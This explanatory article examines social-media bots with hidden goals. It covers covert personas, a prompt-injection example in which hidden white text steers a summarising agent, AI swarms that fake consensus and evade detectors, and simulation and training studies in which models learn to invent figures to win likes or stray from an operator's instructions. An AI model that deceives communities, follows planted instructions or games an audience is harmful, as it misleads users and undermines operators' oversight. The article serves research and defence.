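# Social-media bots with hidden goals and their effects on online communities

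## What a hidden goal is, and why numbers matter on a platform

A social-media bot is an account whose posts, votes or replies come entirely or mostly from software. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts the bot and gives it instructions. Bots are common on Reddit, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter). Many are harmless and post weather warnings, answer routine questions or delete spam. Others pass for people while they promote a product or a political party, or stir up a quarrel. Many now use a language model, an AI system trained on text that can write in ordinary language, so they can hold a conversation as well as post slogans.

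Understanding how bots affect a community requires knowing what they are for and who knows their purpose. The number of bots also matters, because accounts that would have little effect individually may together change what members see and how they talk.

### Bots, agents and personas

The word "bot" has long been too broad. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) traces its use from ELIZA, a 1960s MIT program that impersonated a psychoanalyst, through the crawlers that index pages for search engines, to hijacked computers that send spam. People who write about social media often cite estimates that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, but those estimates include crawlers and similar programs, which never interact with anyone on a platform.

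Some definitions also include a motive. *Social Bots* (2017) repeats one in which the program tries to emulate people and possibly alter their behaviour, though it finds this definition slightly too narrow. It is safer to treat automation and motive separately, since a bot may not be trying to influence anyone. Automation can also be partial. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) lists "cyborgs", accounts that a human operates at some times and a program at others.

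An agent is a language model that takes actions by itself, such as browsing, posting or running programs. A script that posts the tide tables at seven every morning is a bot but not an agent. A persona is the invented identity a bot posts under, including its biography and manner.

Declared bots are openly identified as automated. X's *About automated account labels* gives as examples accounts that find vaccine appointments or warn of disasters. X's *Developer Agreement* requires an automated account to carry a label, name its operator in its profile and link to an account that a human manages. Reddit began showing an "[App]" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts on 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told users that the label means "you're interacting with a machine, not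 a person", as Social Media Today reported. On Moltbook, a network built for AI agents, readers expect bots.

A covert bot carries no such mark and usually uses a made-up persona. The large platforms forbid this. X, for example, bans fake identities used to disrupt or deceive.

### Who knows the goal

A bot has a goal if its posts keep tending towards the same result across different threads and conversation partners, whether or not the software wants anything. The goal is hidden if the readers, the operator or both are unaware of it. This can happen in three ways, and an invented example of each follows.

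Suppose a cookware company opens a cooking forum account for "Marta", an invented retired line cook, and has a language model write her comments. Nineteen in twenty give decent advice about stock and knives, and the twentieth recommends the company's pans. The company knows the account exists to promote its pans, but the forum's members do not. Researchers ran covert bots in r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue against their opinions, and the members there did not know the bots' purpose either.

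Now suppose a volunteer on a hiking forum runs an agent that reads trail websites each morning and posts a summary. A tour company has hidden an instruction on its own page, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to describe the free northern path as dangerous. The summaries start sending hikers to the paid route. The hidden goal is the tour company's, and neither the volunteer nor the readers know about it because the summaries are fluent and plausible. The company could also have offered ready-made instructions for the volunteer to copy, or tampered with the model's training data.

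People do try to influence language models by planting text for them to read. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) describes prompt injection, the planting of instructions that a human reader will probably miss and a language model will process. Its example is a line found in research papers that instructed AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. On a larger scale, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that few humans visit. They infer that the network is aimed at the crawlers that gather training text for language models. That inference is reasonable, but it concerns the network's purpose, not how far such text later steers a bot on a forum.

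In the last case, a hidden goal arises without anyone intending it. For example, a town newspaper might use a bot to keep the comments under its articles lively, with a program that adjusts the bot every night to favour whatever drew the most replies. Because provoking people draws replies, within a month the bot is picking at newcomers until they answer back. Neither the newspaper nor an outsider gave it that goal, which developed from the feedback. Training can also give a model unintended goals before any operator uses it. Schroeder and colleagues expect bots to tune themselves on engagement data in this way, and say that groups of agents may develop their own norms and abandon the limits their makers set. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reserves the top level of its classification for agents that revise their intermediate objectives during a campaign, but cautions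 that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous networks of this kind to be in wide use.

All three bots might post the same sentence, so a reader cannot tell from a comment which bot wrote it. The evidence of each bot's goal is in a different place. The company's files record Marta's purpose, which a leak or a court order could expose. The hiking bot's operator has nothing to reveal, so an investigator would have to examine what the bot read, its instructions and its model. There may be no document that shows the newspaper bot's goal, in which case someone would have to notice or test for a pattern in its behaviour.

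This also limits what labels can do. A label discloses that an account is automated but not what its goal is, so the hiking bot could carry an accurate label and still send people to the wrong path. X suggests that people understand an automated account's purpose better once they know it is automated, and labels may help a little in that way.

### What a platform offers to someone with many accounts

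Coordinated accounts act together under common direction while appearing independent. Several older terms overlap with this one. A sockpuppet is a false identity, usually run by a human. Computer scientists use "sybils" for the false members of a network when one party controls many of them. Astroturfing is the use of such accounts to fake a grassroots movement. Meta, Facebook's owner, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior". *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) quotes this term and separates coordination from inauthenticity. Coordination shows up in data as unusual similarity between accounts, but inauthenticity often isn't visible there. Football fans who all post one hashtag on the night of a final, for example, look coordinated even though nobody is directing them.

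Fake accounts are cheap to create. Most platforms ask a new user to confirm a code sent by text message, and there is a market for these confirmations. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index that tracks their prices daily on more than 500 platforms. Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, reported that the lowest prices were around 8 cents. Registering several accounts on one phone number lowers the cost of each. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses older prices for Google accounts, 14 to 42 cents for a SIM card, and the finding that 58% of abusive accounts were in clusters of five or more on one phone number. At five accounts per card, each costs roughly 3 to 8 cents. The paper presents these figures as a test of its method, not as current prices.

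Some sellers avoid automation. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) documents a campaign in which a client paid about $252 for 2,290 YouTube accounts that gig workers had opened by hand, which defeats any detector that looks for a single creator. Platforms also remove fake accounts at very different rates. According to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, X took down 82% of identified fake accounts, Facebook 39% and TikTok 4%.

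What the accounts can do depends on the platform. Reddit, with 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025, consists of communities called subreddits, each with its own subject. Members post links or text, comment underneath, and vote each item up or down, one vote per account. An item's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the score helps decide who sees it. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) gives the formula by which a subreddit then ranked its posts:

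log(*u* − *d*) − age/750

Here *u* and *d* are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, the logarithm is base ten, and age is in minutes. A post gains as much from the nine votes that take it from one net vote to ten as from the ninety that take it from ten to a hundred. After twelve and a half hours, a post needs ten times as many net votes as a new one to rank equally. Someone with nine spare accounts and good timing can therefore make a post much more visible.

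Reddit has since made its rankings more complex. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) lists recency, votes and the rate of comments as the likely factors in the site-wide r/popular feed, and Reddit's "Best" feed on phones now adapts to each user. In experiments on the live site, early votes affected how posts and comments fared. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), posts randomly given an upvote were 24.6% more likely than untouched posts to end with a score of at least 2,000, though few posts reach that score, so the figure rests on a small group. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) attributes the effect mainly to visibility, and adds that in a long thread a single early downvote may be enough to push a comment out of the default view.

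Volunteer moderators write each subreddit's rules, remove posts and ban accounts, often with the help of declared bots. Reddit's employees enforce the site-wide rules. Moderators can see an account's public history but not the network address or phone number behind it, so it is hard for them to prove that one person runs ten accounts.

X has no comparable closed space. A post spreads in a branching tree as people repost it to their followers, some of whom repost it in turn. Di Marco and colleagues used 49,331 such trees from the 2019 British general election, the largest of which held 9,066 accounts. They had to use reconstructed trees because X's data link every repost to the original author and omit whoever passed it on. In one standard model, each sharer has one chance of getting each follower to repost. If that chance is 1%, a person who follows one sharer has a 1% chance of reposting,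 and a person who follows twenty has about an 18% chance. The model treats the twenty chances as independent, which they would not be if seeing the post repeatedly made the reader bored or suspicious.

Facebook has pages and groups. A page represents a business, cause or celebrity. Its managers post under the page's name, and followers may see the posts in their feeds. A group is closer to a subreddit, with members, rules, and administrators who can admit people, approve posts and remove those who break the rules. Facebook uses comments, reactions and shares to help decide which posts to show. An operator might run a page to gather an audience, then use personas to share its posts in groups as if they had found the posts by chance.

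People who cannot check a claim look at how many others seem to accept it, which is sensible as long as the others made up their own minds. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people's opinions change more in response to what their peers appear to think than in response to evidence. Day and colleagues argue that people take volume and repetition as signs of collective intent. Coordinated accounts exploit this habit by producing a fabricated consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. The same praise looks like a widely held opinion when ten accounts each post it once, but is only a nuisance when one account posts it ten times. This is a scale effect, meaning an effect that many accounts have together but one alone would not.

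For years, social-media bots were limited by their writing. Twitter's openness to outside software filled it with automated accounts, and by 2010 a small network of them was smearing a candidate in a Massachusetts election, as Gorwa and Guilbeault recount. Those accounts followed scripts, so they repeated themselves and could barely answer a question, and they could be identified because they posted the same things at the same times. An operator who wanted variety had to hire people, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did with its offices of paid commenters. Language models removed much of that expense. One operator can now give each persona its own memory, slang and posting hours, and have it answer replies, while all the personas work towards the same goal.

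### Discussion norms, and how a change would show

A discussion norm is a shared expectation in a community about who may say what, and how. Most norms are unwritten, and newcomers learn them by watching what other members thank or rebuke people for.

Researchers cannot observe an expectation directly, so they measure the behavior it shapes. To learn who speaks, they can look at how many members post, what share of posts comes from the most active few, and whether regulars stop posting. They can track tone by counting insults, hedges and apologies, and disagreement by measuring the share of replies that contest a post and whether dissenters come back after a hostile reception. Falling trust would appear as accusations that other members are bots, or as fewer replies to strangers. Moderators' edits, removals and bans show how the rules have changed and been enforced.

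None of these is a norm, and each can change for other reasons. If a hundred quarrelsome bots join a forum, its average tone worsens immediately, even if every human member writes just as before, so researchers have to exclude the bots' posts first. Departures can also mislead. If a forum has ninety courteous members and ten rude ones, and fifty of the courteous members leave, the rude share rises from a tenth to a fifth even though nobody's manners have changed. To show that the norm itself had changed, a researcher would want to follow the same people over time and see whether they now tolerate, or even reward, behavior they used to criticize.

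## Theory and simulation: how a few accounts could change a whole community

A community can start behaving very differently even when hardly any of its members have changed. Mathematical models show how this can happen. Researchers can run the same simulated community twice, once with a bot and once without, which nobody can do on a real forum. But the modeller chooses what the simulated community is like, so a model can show that a few accounts could change a whole community without showing how many real communities are that easily changed.

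### Thresholds

Many decisions depend on how many other people have already made them. Someone on a forum might mock a newcomer only after five others have done it. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a riot, but he meant the model to apply to any choice between two options, such as whether to go on strike or whether to walk out of a boring lecture.

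In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anybody. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the same person would break the window, but the riot would end there because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters and would see only one. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

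If the second crowd were on a forum where joining in means insulting a newcomer, one bot that posts insults whatever anyone else does would raise the number of people joining in from one to 100. The bot and the person with threshold 0 make two, so both people with threshold 2 join in. That makes four, and the insults spread until everyone has taken part. The bot can have this effect only because the members take it for a person.

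Granovetter writes the process as a rule:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the proportion who have joined by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that for a whole group of *N* people to join, more than *L* people must have a threshold of *L* or lower at every level *L* from 0 to *N* − 1. The altered crowd fails this test at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower. Bots that always act count towards the total at every level, so one bot is enough to make up a shortfall of one person.

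Wider gaps take more bots to fill. Suppose that ten members of a forum insult newcomers unprompted, and the other ninety would join in only after seeing sixty others do it. Adding 49 bots that insult newcomers brings the total to 59 and no one else joins, but a 50th bot brings in all ninety. No number of bots will recruit a member who would never insult a newcomer.

Crowds with the same average threshold can withstand different numbers of bots. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is below about 12.2, no more than about six people join. Just above that figure, nearly everyone does. Adding bots to his rule gives equally abrupt results. With a standard deviation of 10, three bots draw in two or three people, and a fourth draws in almost the whole crowd. With a standard deviation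 of 5, twelve bots draw in less than one person on average, and a thirteenth starts the cascade. Neither bot operators nor moderators can see people's thresholds, so they would not know beforehand how many bots it would take.

Chance matters too, because a different set of people turns up each time. Granovetter imagines a city with equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99, from which crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody with threshold 0. Another 14% have exactly one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So in about half the crowds, at most one person riots. If a bot joined every crowd, that share would fall to about 23%. Forum threads resemble these crowds because each draws a different handful of members. A bot that posted in all of them might therefore make quarrels more frequent without being the obvious cause of any particular one.

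The single-bot result is fragile, however. Granovetter also tried giving friends more weight than strangers. If friends count double, 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 can be enough for a person with a threshold of 50%. When 15 of the 20 people he knows are rioting, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, so he joins. But when Granovetter simulated friendship networks in the crowd where everyone had joined, the most common result was a single rioter. The people with the next-lowest thresholds often had friends who had not joined, and those friends counted for more. This gives a bot operator a reason to maintain a persona until members treat it as a friend.

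Granovetter's original article contained no empirical test, and Macy and Evtushenko question its assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their model, a person's chance of acting rises as the crowd approaches their threshold. At the lower of their two main levels of randomness, someone who needs two rioters and sees one has about a 45% chance of joining. This small amount of randomness made the outcome much less sensitive to one missing person, because someone would usually join before their threshold was reached. It would also make a single bot less important. Experimenters have since looked for tipping points in groups of real people, but the thresholds of people on an actual forum remain unknown.

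### Silence

A few accounts might also change a community by making other people stop talking. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974 that people fear isolation and watch which opinions those around them express. Those who feel outnumbered keep quiet. Their silence makes their side look smaller than it is, which discourages others who agree with them. She called this the spiral of silence. A minority view can then look like the consensus even if nobody has changed their mind.

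Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated this process and added bots. Their network grows by preferential attachment, meaning newcomers tend to link to people who already have many links, so a few accounts become very well connected. Every simulated person is for or against some proposal and never changes sides. Each also has a fixed willingness to self-censor and a confidence level that depends on what their neighbours in the network say. People speak as long as their confidence exceeds their willingness to self-censor.

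Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, reused these rules and set out the arithmetic. If *s* of a person's neighbours openly support her view and *o* openly oppose it, the local climate of opinion is

(*s* − *o*) / (*s* + *o*)

and at every step this figure is added to her underlying confidence score, which begins somewhere between 0 and 1 and cannot fall below 0. Neighbours who say nothing do not count. Suppose five neighbours speak on each side. The climate is zero and her confidence holds steady. Two bots join the opposing side, and the climate becomes −2/12, or about −0.17. If nothing else changes, her score reaches zero within six steps, however confident she was at the start. The bots do not have to argue well to achieve this. They only have to keep posting.

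In Ross and colleagues' simulation, bots making up 2–4% of the network were enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases. This figure is easy to overstate, because it comes from a highly polarised setting and because each side of an evenly divided population with no bots would be expected to prevail about half the time. If tipping the climate means that the bots' side prevails, the bots raised its chances from about one half to two thirds, which is a large effect for so few accounts but far from enough to control the outcome.

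The result also depends on the bots' positions in the network and how densely people are connected. Without manipulation, the best-connected person's opinion became the consensus in 60–70% of runs. People in dense networks agree more completely because everyone hears the same majority.

Cabrera and colleagues found that the initial division of opinion mattered most. In their model, which had no bots, a side that started with less than about 30% of the population ended up almost entirely silent. A small number of bots can determine which side prevails when opinion is evenly split, but this would be much harder if they backed a view that few people held.

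Separate communities protected minority views in simulations by Cabrera and colleagues. The simulations covered 1,000 people in ten communities, with 500 runs for each arrangement and a roughly constant overall number of links. The share still voicing the less common view was 20% when the communities had no links to one another, but settled at around 1.5% when links between them were plentiful. This suggests that a site of loosely connected forums, such as Reddit, would be harder to silence as a whole than a single open network. But silencing one forum could take only a few accounts, since 3% of 200 regular members is six.

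These simulations leave out persuasion, and they have not been checked against a real community. Checking them would mean asking many members what they believe and whether they say it in public. Cabrera and colleagues cite modest evidence for the first step in the process, from research in which what people saw online only slightly affected their estimate of what everyone else thought.

Models also differ on where an operator should place bots. *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019) describes a simulation in which people have limited attention and prefer good information to bad. In it, bots did more damage by targeting random users than by targeting the best-connected ones, and reaching a critical fraction of the network mattered more than writing eye-catching posts. The simulation measured the quality of the information in circulation, whereas Ross and colleagues measured who was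 still speaking, so both results could be correct. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs set out to explain an observational finding, that bots' posts spread quickly although bots have very little contact with people. In their model, poorly connected bots could still spread a falsehood through chain reactions, as the few people they reached influenced others.

### The argument about AI swarms

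The bots in these models do almost nothing but hold a position, and people count them as peers by assumption. In a January 2026 paper in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues argue that language models could now make that assumption true on a large scale. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

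The argument begins with personas that remember their conversations, so they can stay in a community for months and become familiar names. Software can map who talks to whom, which lets an operator choose communities that look receptive and fit each persona to its community. The variety among the personas also helps them evade detectors.

Once inside a community, the swarm adjusts its messages to people's reactions, potentially through millions of small tests, and shares the successful versions among its personas. Personas in many separate communities then fabricate a consensus by expressing the same view in different words and liking one another's posts, and people who take their cues from peers adjust their opinions. Schroeder and colleagues add that a crowd's combined judgement can be better than an expert's only when its members judge independently, which the personas do not. The swarm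 might also work from the edges of a network, where mobilisation often begins, and push people past their thresholds for acting.

Only parts of this chain are documented. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which language models changed deeply held beliefs. They also cite the use of deepfakes and fabricated news outlets around the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. None of these examples is a case of a swarm operating undetected in a community and shifting its opinions. They describe the routes from swarms to political harm as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts and make money. They also mention trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller groups and relying more on verified news outlets.

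Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, fits their argument poorly. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign of how slow and expensive human-run campaigns were, and note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But such concentrated exposure means the posts had limited reach, and cheaper writing does not by itself put posts in front of new people. The limited human contact that Keijzer and Mäs describe points to the same difficulty. Infiltration is supposed to solve this problem, so it is the step that most needs evidence.

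Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to persuade people by faking agreement, and they also expect people to lose trust in what strangers write online. The second harm would limit the first, because the more people distrust strangers, the less a crowd of strangers can persuade them. A community could still suffer from both at different times, or some members could be taken in while others withdrew.

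Schroeder and colleagues do not expect to prevent manipulation entirely, so they propose defences meant to make it more expensive and riskier. Platforms would monitor continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination, with public audits, and would judge whether accounts were authentic and independent without ruling on whether their posts were true. They would also stop paying for content spread by swarms and discount artificial engagement when ranking posts. Users could switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. Researchers would test detectors against simulated swarms. Cryptographic proofs that let verified people post anonymously, along with small subscription fees, could strengthen identity checks. An international "AI Influence Observatory" would collect evidence and publish incident reports.

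Schroeder and colleagues themselves raise many of the objections to these measures. Swarms can learn to imitate grassroots movements, which can themselves look coordinated. Swarms could also sabotage the shields by reporting genuine users. Millions of people have no identity documents, and dissidents may need anonymity to stay safe. Governments could use detection mandates to punish platforms they dislike. They consider the most dangerous proposal to be deploying openly labelled defensive agents that answer manipulation with counter-messages, because a government could turn such agents against its critics. The researchers also don't think well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because honest operators cannot use deception and platforms often reward outrage.

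### Simulated campaigns among language models

Researchers have begun to test parts of this argument by simulating small social networks of language-model agents. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Twitter-like network of 50 agents. Ten were campaigners instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American election, and half of these users leaned towards the campaign's politics. The researchers ran each arrangement three times, for 50 rounds each time.

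In some arrangements, the campaigners knew only their shared goal. In others, they also had a list of their teammates. In a third kind, they met every five rounds to review results and agree on a strategy.

| Average outcome | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to other campaigners | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts (ordinary users: 0.61–0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
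| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Posts in an average cascade | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Giving agents a list of their teammates worked nearly as well on several measures as having them plan together. An operator might therefore not need to direct a campaign in detail, and there might be no plan for investigators to find. But most of the coordination was already present when the agents had only a common goal. The gains in reach were modest, the number of comments per post hardly changed, and the campaigners did not attract a more varied audience.

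The similarity scores give some reason to doubt that swarms will be hard to detect. The campaigners wrote far more alike than the ordinary users did, and pairs of them re-shared the same posts much more often. Detectors look for both patterns. The agents did not vary their behaviour enough to be inconspicuous, though nobody had told them to hide, and better-instructed agents might do so. The campaigners made up a fifth of the network, several times the share of bots in Ross and colleagues' result. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users who repeated the hashtag were not necessarily endorsing the candidate.

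Measuring a change of opinion is harder, because simulated people change their opinions even when nobody is campaigning. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) accounted for this by comparing each campaign with runs that had the same network, personas and starting attitudes but no campaign. Each of 30 agents had an invented persona and a starting attitude, followed four others, and rewrote a short statement of its opinion every round. Two campaign agents, one arguing for a claim and one against it, could each deliver 250 messages over 25 rounds, which were followed by eight rounds without campaign messages. A separate model then scored every statement from −1 (full rejection) to +1 (full acceptance). The experiment covered eight claims and 992 runs.

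Without any campaign, average opinion moved by as much as 0.15 in either direction, away from the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and towards the well-supported claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality. On the autism claim, this baseline drift accounted for about two fifths of the apparent change when both sides campaigned. A researcher without a matched comparison would have attributed the whole change to the campaigns. The agents' opinions also grew more alike on every topic without a campaign, losing 29–45% of their variance.

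The timing of the messages mattered. The side arguing that economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions gained 0.15 when it spent its budget early and its opponent spent late, but only 0.03 when both spent late. It did best when the two schedules differed, while its opponent generally did best when they matched, so no pair of schedules suited both. When Nasim and Fay replaced the language models with agents that averaged numbers, as in older models of opinion change, both sides always did best by spending late.

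There are good reasons to doubt that simulated people behave like real ones. In a pilot, Nasim and Fay let the agents choose their own opening opinions, and every agent hedged so much that it scored exactly zero. The disagreement in the main experiment existed because the researchers assigned it. Nasim and Fay also cite a comparison with real group discussions on more than a hundred topics, in which language models playing people converged too much. A simulation with that bias would exaggerate how easily a community comes to agree. Their agents also had to state an opinion every round, so the spiral of silence could not occur. Nasim and Fay therefore present their findings as facts about artificial populations and make no claim about human ones.

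The campaign agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, often did not follow instructions to argue against strong evidence. The agent assigned to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism argued the opposite in 97% of its messages. The agent assigned to deny that vaccination saves children's lives argued that it does in 58% of its messages. On the autism claim, an operator who looked only at the instructions and the number of messages delivered would have believed that two campaigns were opposing each other, when both were debunking the claim.

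## Experiments on models: how a bot comes to pursue goals its operator did not choose

A bot's training, as well as its operator's instructions, influences what it posts. Training probably explains why Nasim and Fay's campaign agent defended the vaccine it was told to attack. It can also make a bot less honest than its operator asked it to be. Some researchers have produced this effect by training models to please an audience. Others have planted a goal in a model to see whether investigators could find it.

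These experiments compare models before and after training, so they can show that a certain kind of training changes what a model writes, but not how many bots on live platforms have had that training.

### Training on what readers like

The invented newspaper bot described earlier learned each night from whatever had drawn the most replies. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried something similar in simulation. The title alludes to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*).

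In the social-media part of the experiment, a model receives a news article and instructions to write a post that will get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". It reasons in writing, then writes the post, and does this twice for each article. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then plays twenty readers, each based on a short biography. Each reader writes down some thoughts about the two posts and likes one, and the post with more likes wins. El and Zou did this for 1,024 articles, trained the model on the results, and tested it on another 1,024.

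They used two models with about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried two training methods. The simpler one, rejection fine-tuning, discards the losing post and trains the model to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning that led to it. Training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

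loss = −average of log *p*(*w* | *a*)

Here *a* is the article, *w* is the winning post with its reasoning, and *p*(*w* | *a*) is the probability that the model would write *w* when given *a*. Reducing the loss makes the model more likely to write the winning posts and others like them. The formula has no term for accuracy, so accuracy matters only if readers vote for it, and these readers can't check the two posts because they don't see the article.

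The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each of the twenty readers wrote about the two posts. Their comments may show which part of the winning post appealed to them, while their votes show only which post won.

A small preference among readers can have a large effect if the process repeats. Suppose a model makes up a figure in 2% of its posts, and a post with a made-up figure beats one without it three times in four. About 3% of the winning posts will then contain a made-up figure. If the model learns to write posts in the same proportions as the winners each round, the share passes 60% after ten rounds, even though nobody has asked for false figures. If readers preferred posts without figures, the same process would make false ones rarer. El and Zou trained each model for only one round, so they did not test whether the effect builds up.

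### How many posts changed

El and Zou counted a post as disinformation if it contained a number or other quantitative claim that was not in the article. In their example, an article about a bombing in Quetta reported at least 78 deaths, and a trained model's post gave the figure as 80. This definition misses false stories that contain no numbers, and it also counts correct figures as disinformation if they came from outside the article.

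The 188.6% increase in social-media disinformation reported in the abstract is for the Qwen model after training with text feedback. Its share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% (from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49). The Llama model's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% (from about 80 posts to about 57). Even after training, the Qwen model invented figures less often than the Llama model did.

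The abstract's "7.5% engagement boost" means that simulated readers preferred the trained Qwen model's post to the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, 7.5 percentage points above an even split. It does not mean that a post would get 7.5% more likes on a real platform, where it competes with thousands of others and a ranking formula affects whether users see it.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The table shows the share of social-media posts that contained invented figures with each kind of reader.

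| Model and readers | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, readers with biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, readers with biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, demographic readers | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, demographic readers | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

All eight trained models won more than half of their contests against the untrained versions, but only three invented figures more often. So training for likes did not reliably increase disinformation, even in simulation. Disinformation rose with both sets of readers only for the Qwen model with text feedback.

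The first column also shows roughly how much these rates vary by chance. The untrained models had learned nothing from either audience, yet their rates differ between the two experiments by about one percentage point for Qwen and two for Llama. The Llama model's apparent improvement is hardly larger than that two-point difference. El and Zou's error margins come from running the judge three times, so they do not cover any variation from retraining the models.

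The evidence is more consistent for populist language in election speeches, which became more common in all eight cases. With biographical readers and rejection fine-tuning, for instance, the share of the Qwen model's speeches containing it rose from 26.7% to 30.0%. Misleading sales pitches also increased in all eight cases, though often by less than the margin of error. The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was because it combines results from different training runs. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from the Llama model with text feedback, but the rises in disinformation and populism reported alongside it come from the Qwen model with rejection fine-tuning.

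### Weak points in the evidence

A third model, GPT-4o, judged which posts contained invented figures. It agreed with a human check on 18 of 20 social-media posts, which is respectable, but even a small error rate matters when such posts are rare. If it wrongly flagged one accurate post in a hundred, those errors would account for about ten of the untrained Qwen model's 17 flagged posts. In related experiments reported in *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of answers several times, changing only the judging model and the cut-off rules. The share of answers rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

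El and Zou also did not test a model trained on randomly chosen posts, so some of the change might have come from the extra training itself rather than from what readers liked. Other studies make this plausible. Gupta and colleagues trained the same Llama model on harmless statements of unpopular taste, and 5.88% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions then counted as misaligned. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that models became less truthful after training on ordinary Reddit posts, with no reward for popularity. However, *KARMA* (2026) describes training on a reward learned from Reddit conversations as safer than training directly on hostile Reddit text, so using people's reactions is not always the more harmful choice.

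The simulated readers are another weak point. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) collects evidence that simulated readers exaggerate the effect of rewriting a headline, and that simulated customers show half the resistance of real people who decided not to buy. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara identify biases in how models simulate belief in misinformation, including a tendency to neglect people's social networks. On a real forum, a reader who knows the subject can point out that a figure is wrong, and El and Zou acknowledge that this might discourage a model from inventing figures.

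They also tested one result on people, in the sales task. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions that the Llama model wrote before and after training with text feedback. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, although each person made about 24 choices and the calculation treats them as independent. Nobody has done the same for social-media posts or tested whether people prefer the posts with invented figures.

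Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones might behave differently, though not necessarily better. *MemeEconomy* (2026) put ten models under simulated economic pressure without further training and found more misaligned behaviour in all ten, with some of the largest increases in the most capable models. That is a different kind of pressure, so the evidence is only indirect.

No one seems to have published a direct replication of El and Zou's experiment. Researchers and operators could probably afford the training, since each run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task but allowed the sales and social-media tasks.

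### Changing only the audience

A later experiment comes closer to showing that the audience itself causes the change. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in conversations with simulated users and rewarded it according to how each user felt at the end. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model could not see which ones. The researchers varied only the share of these users, from none to half.

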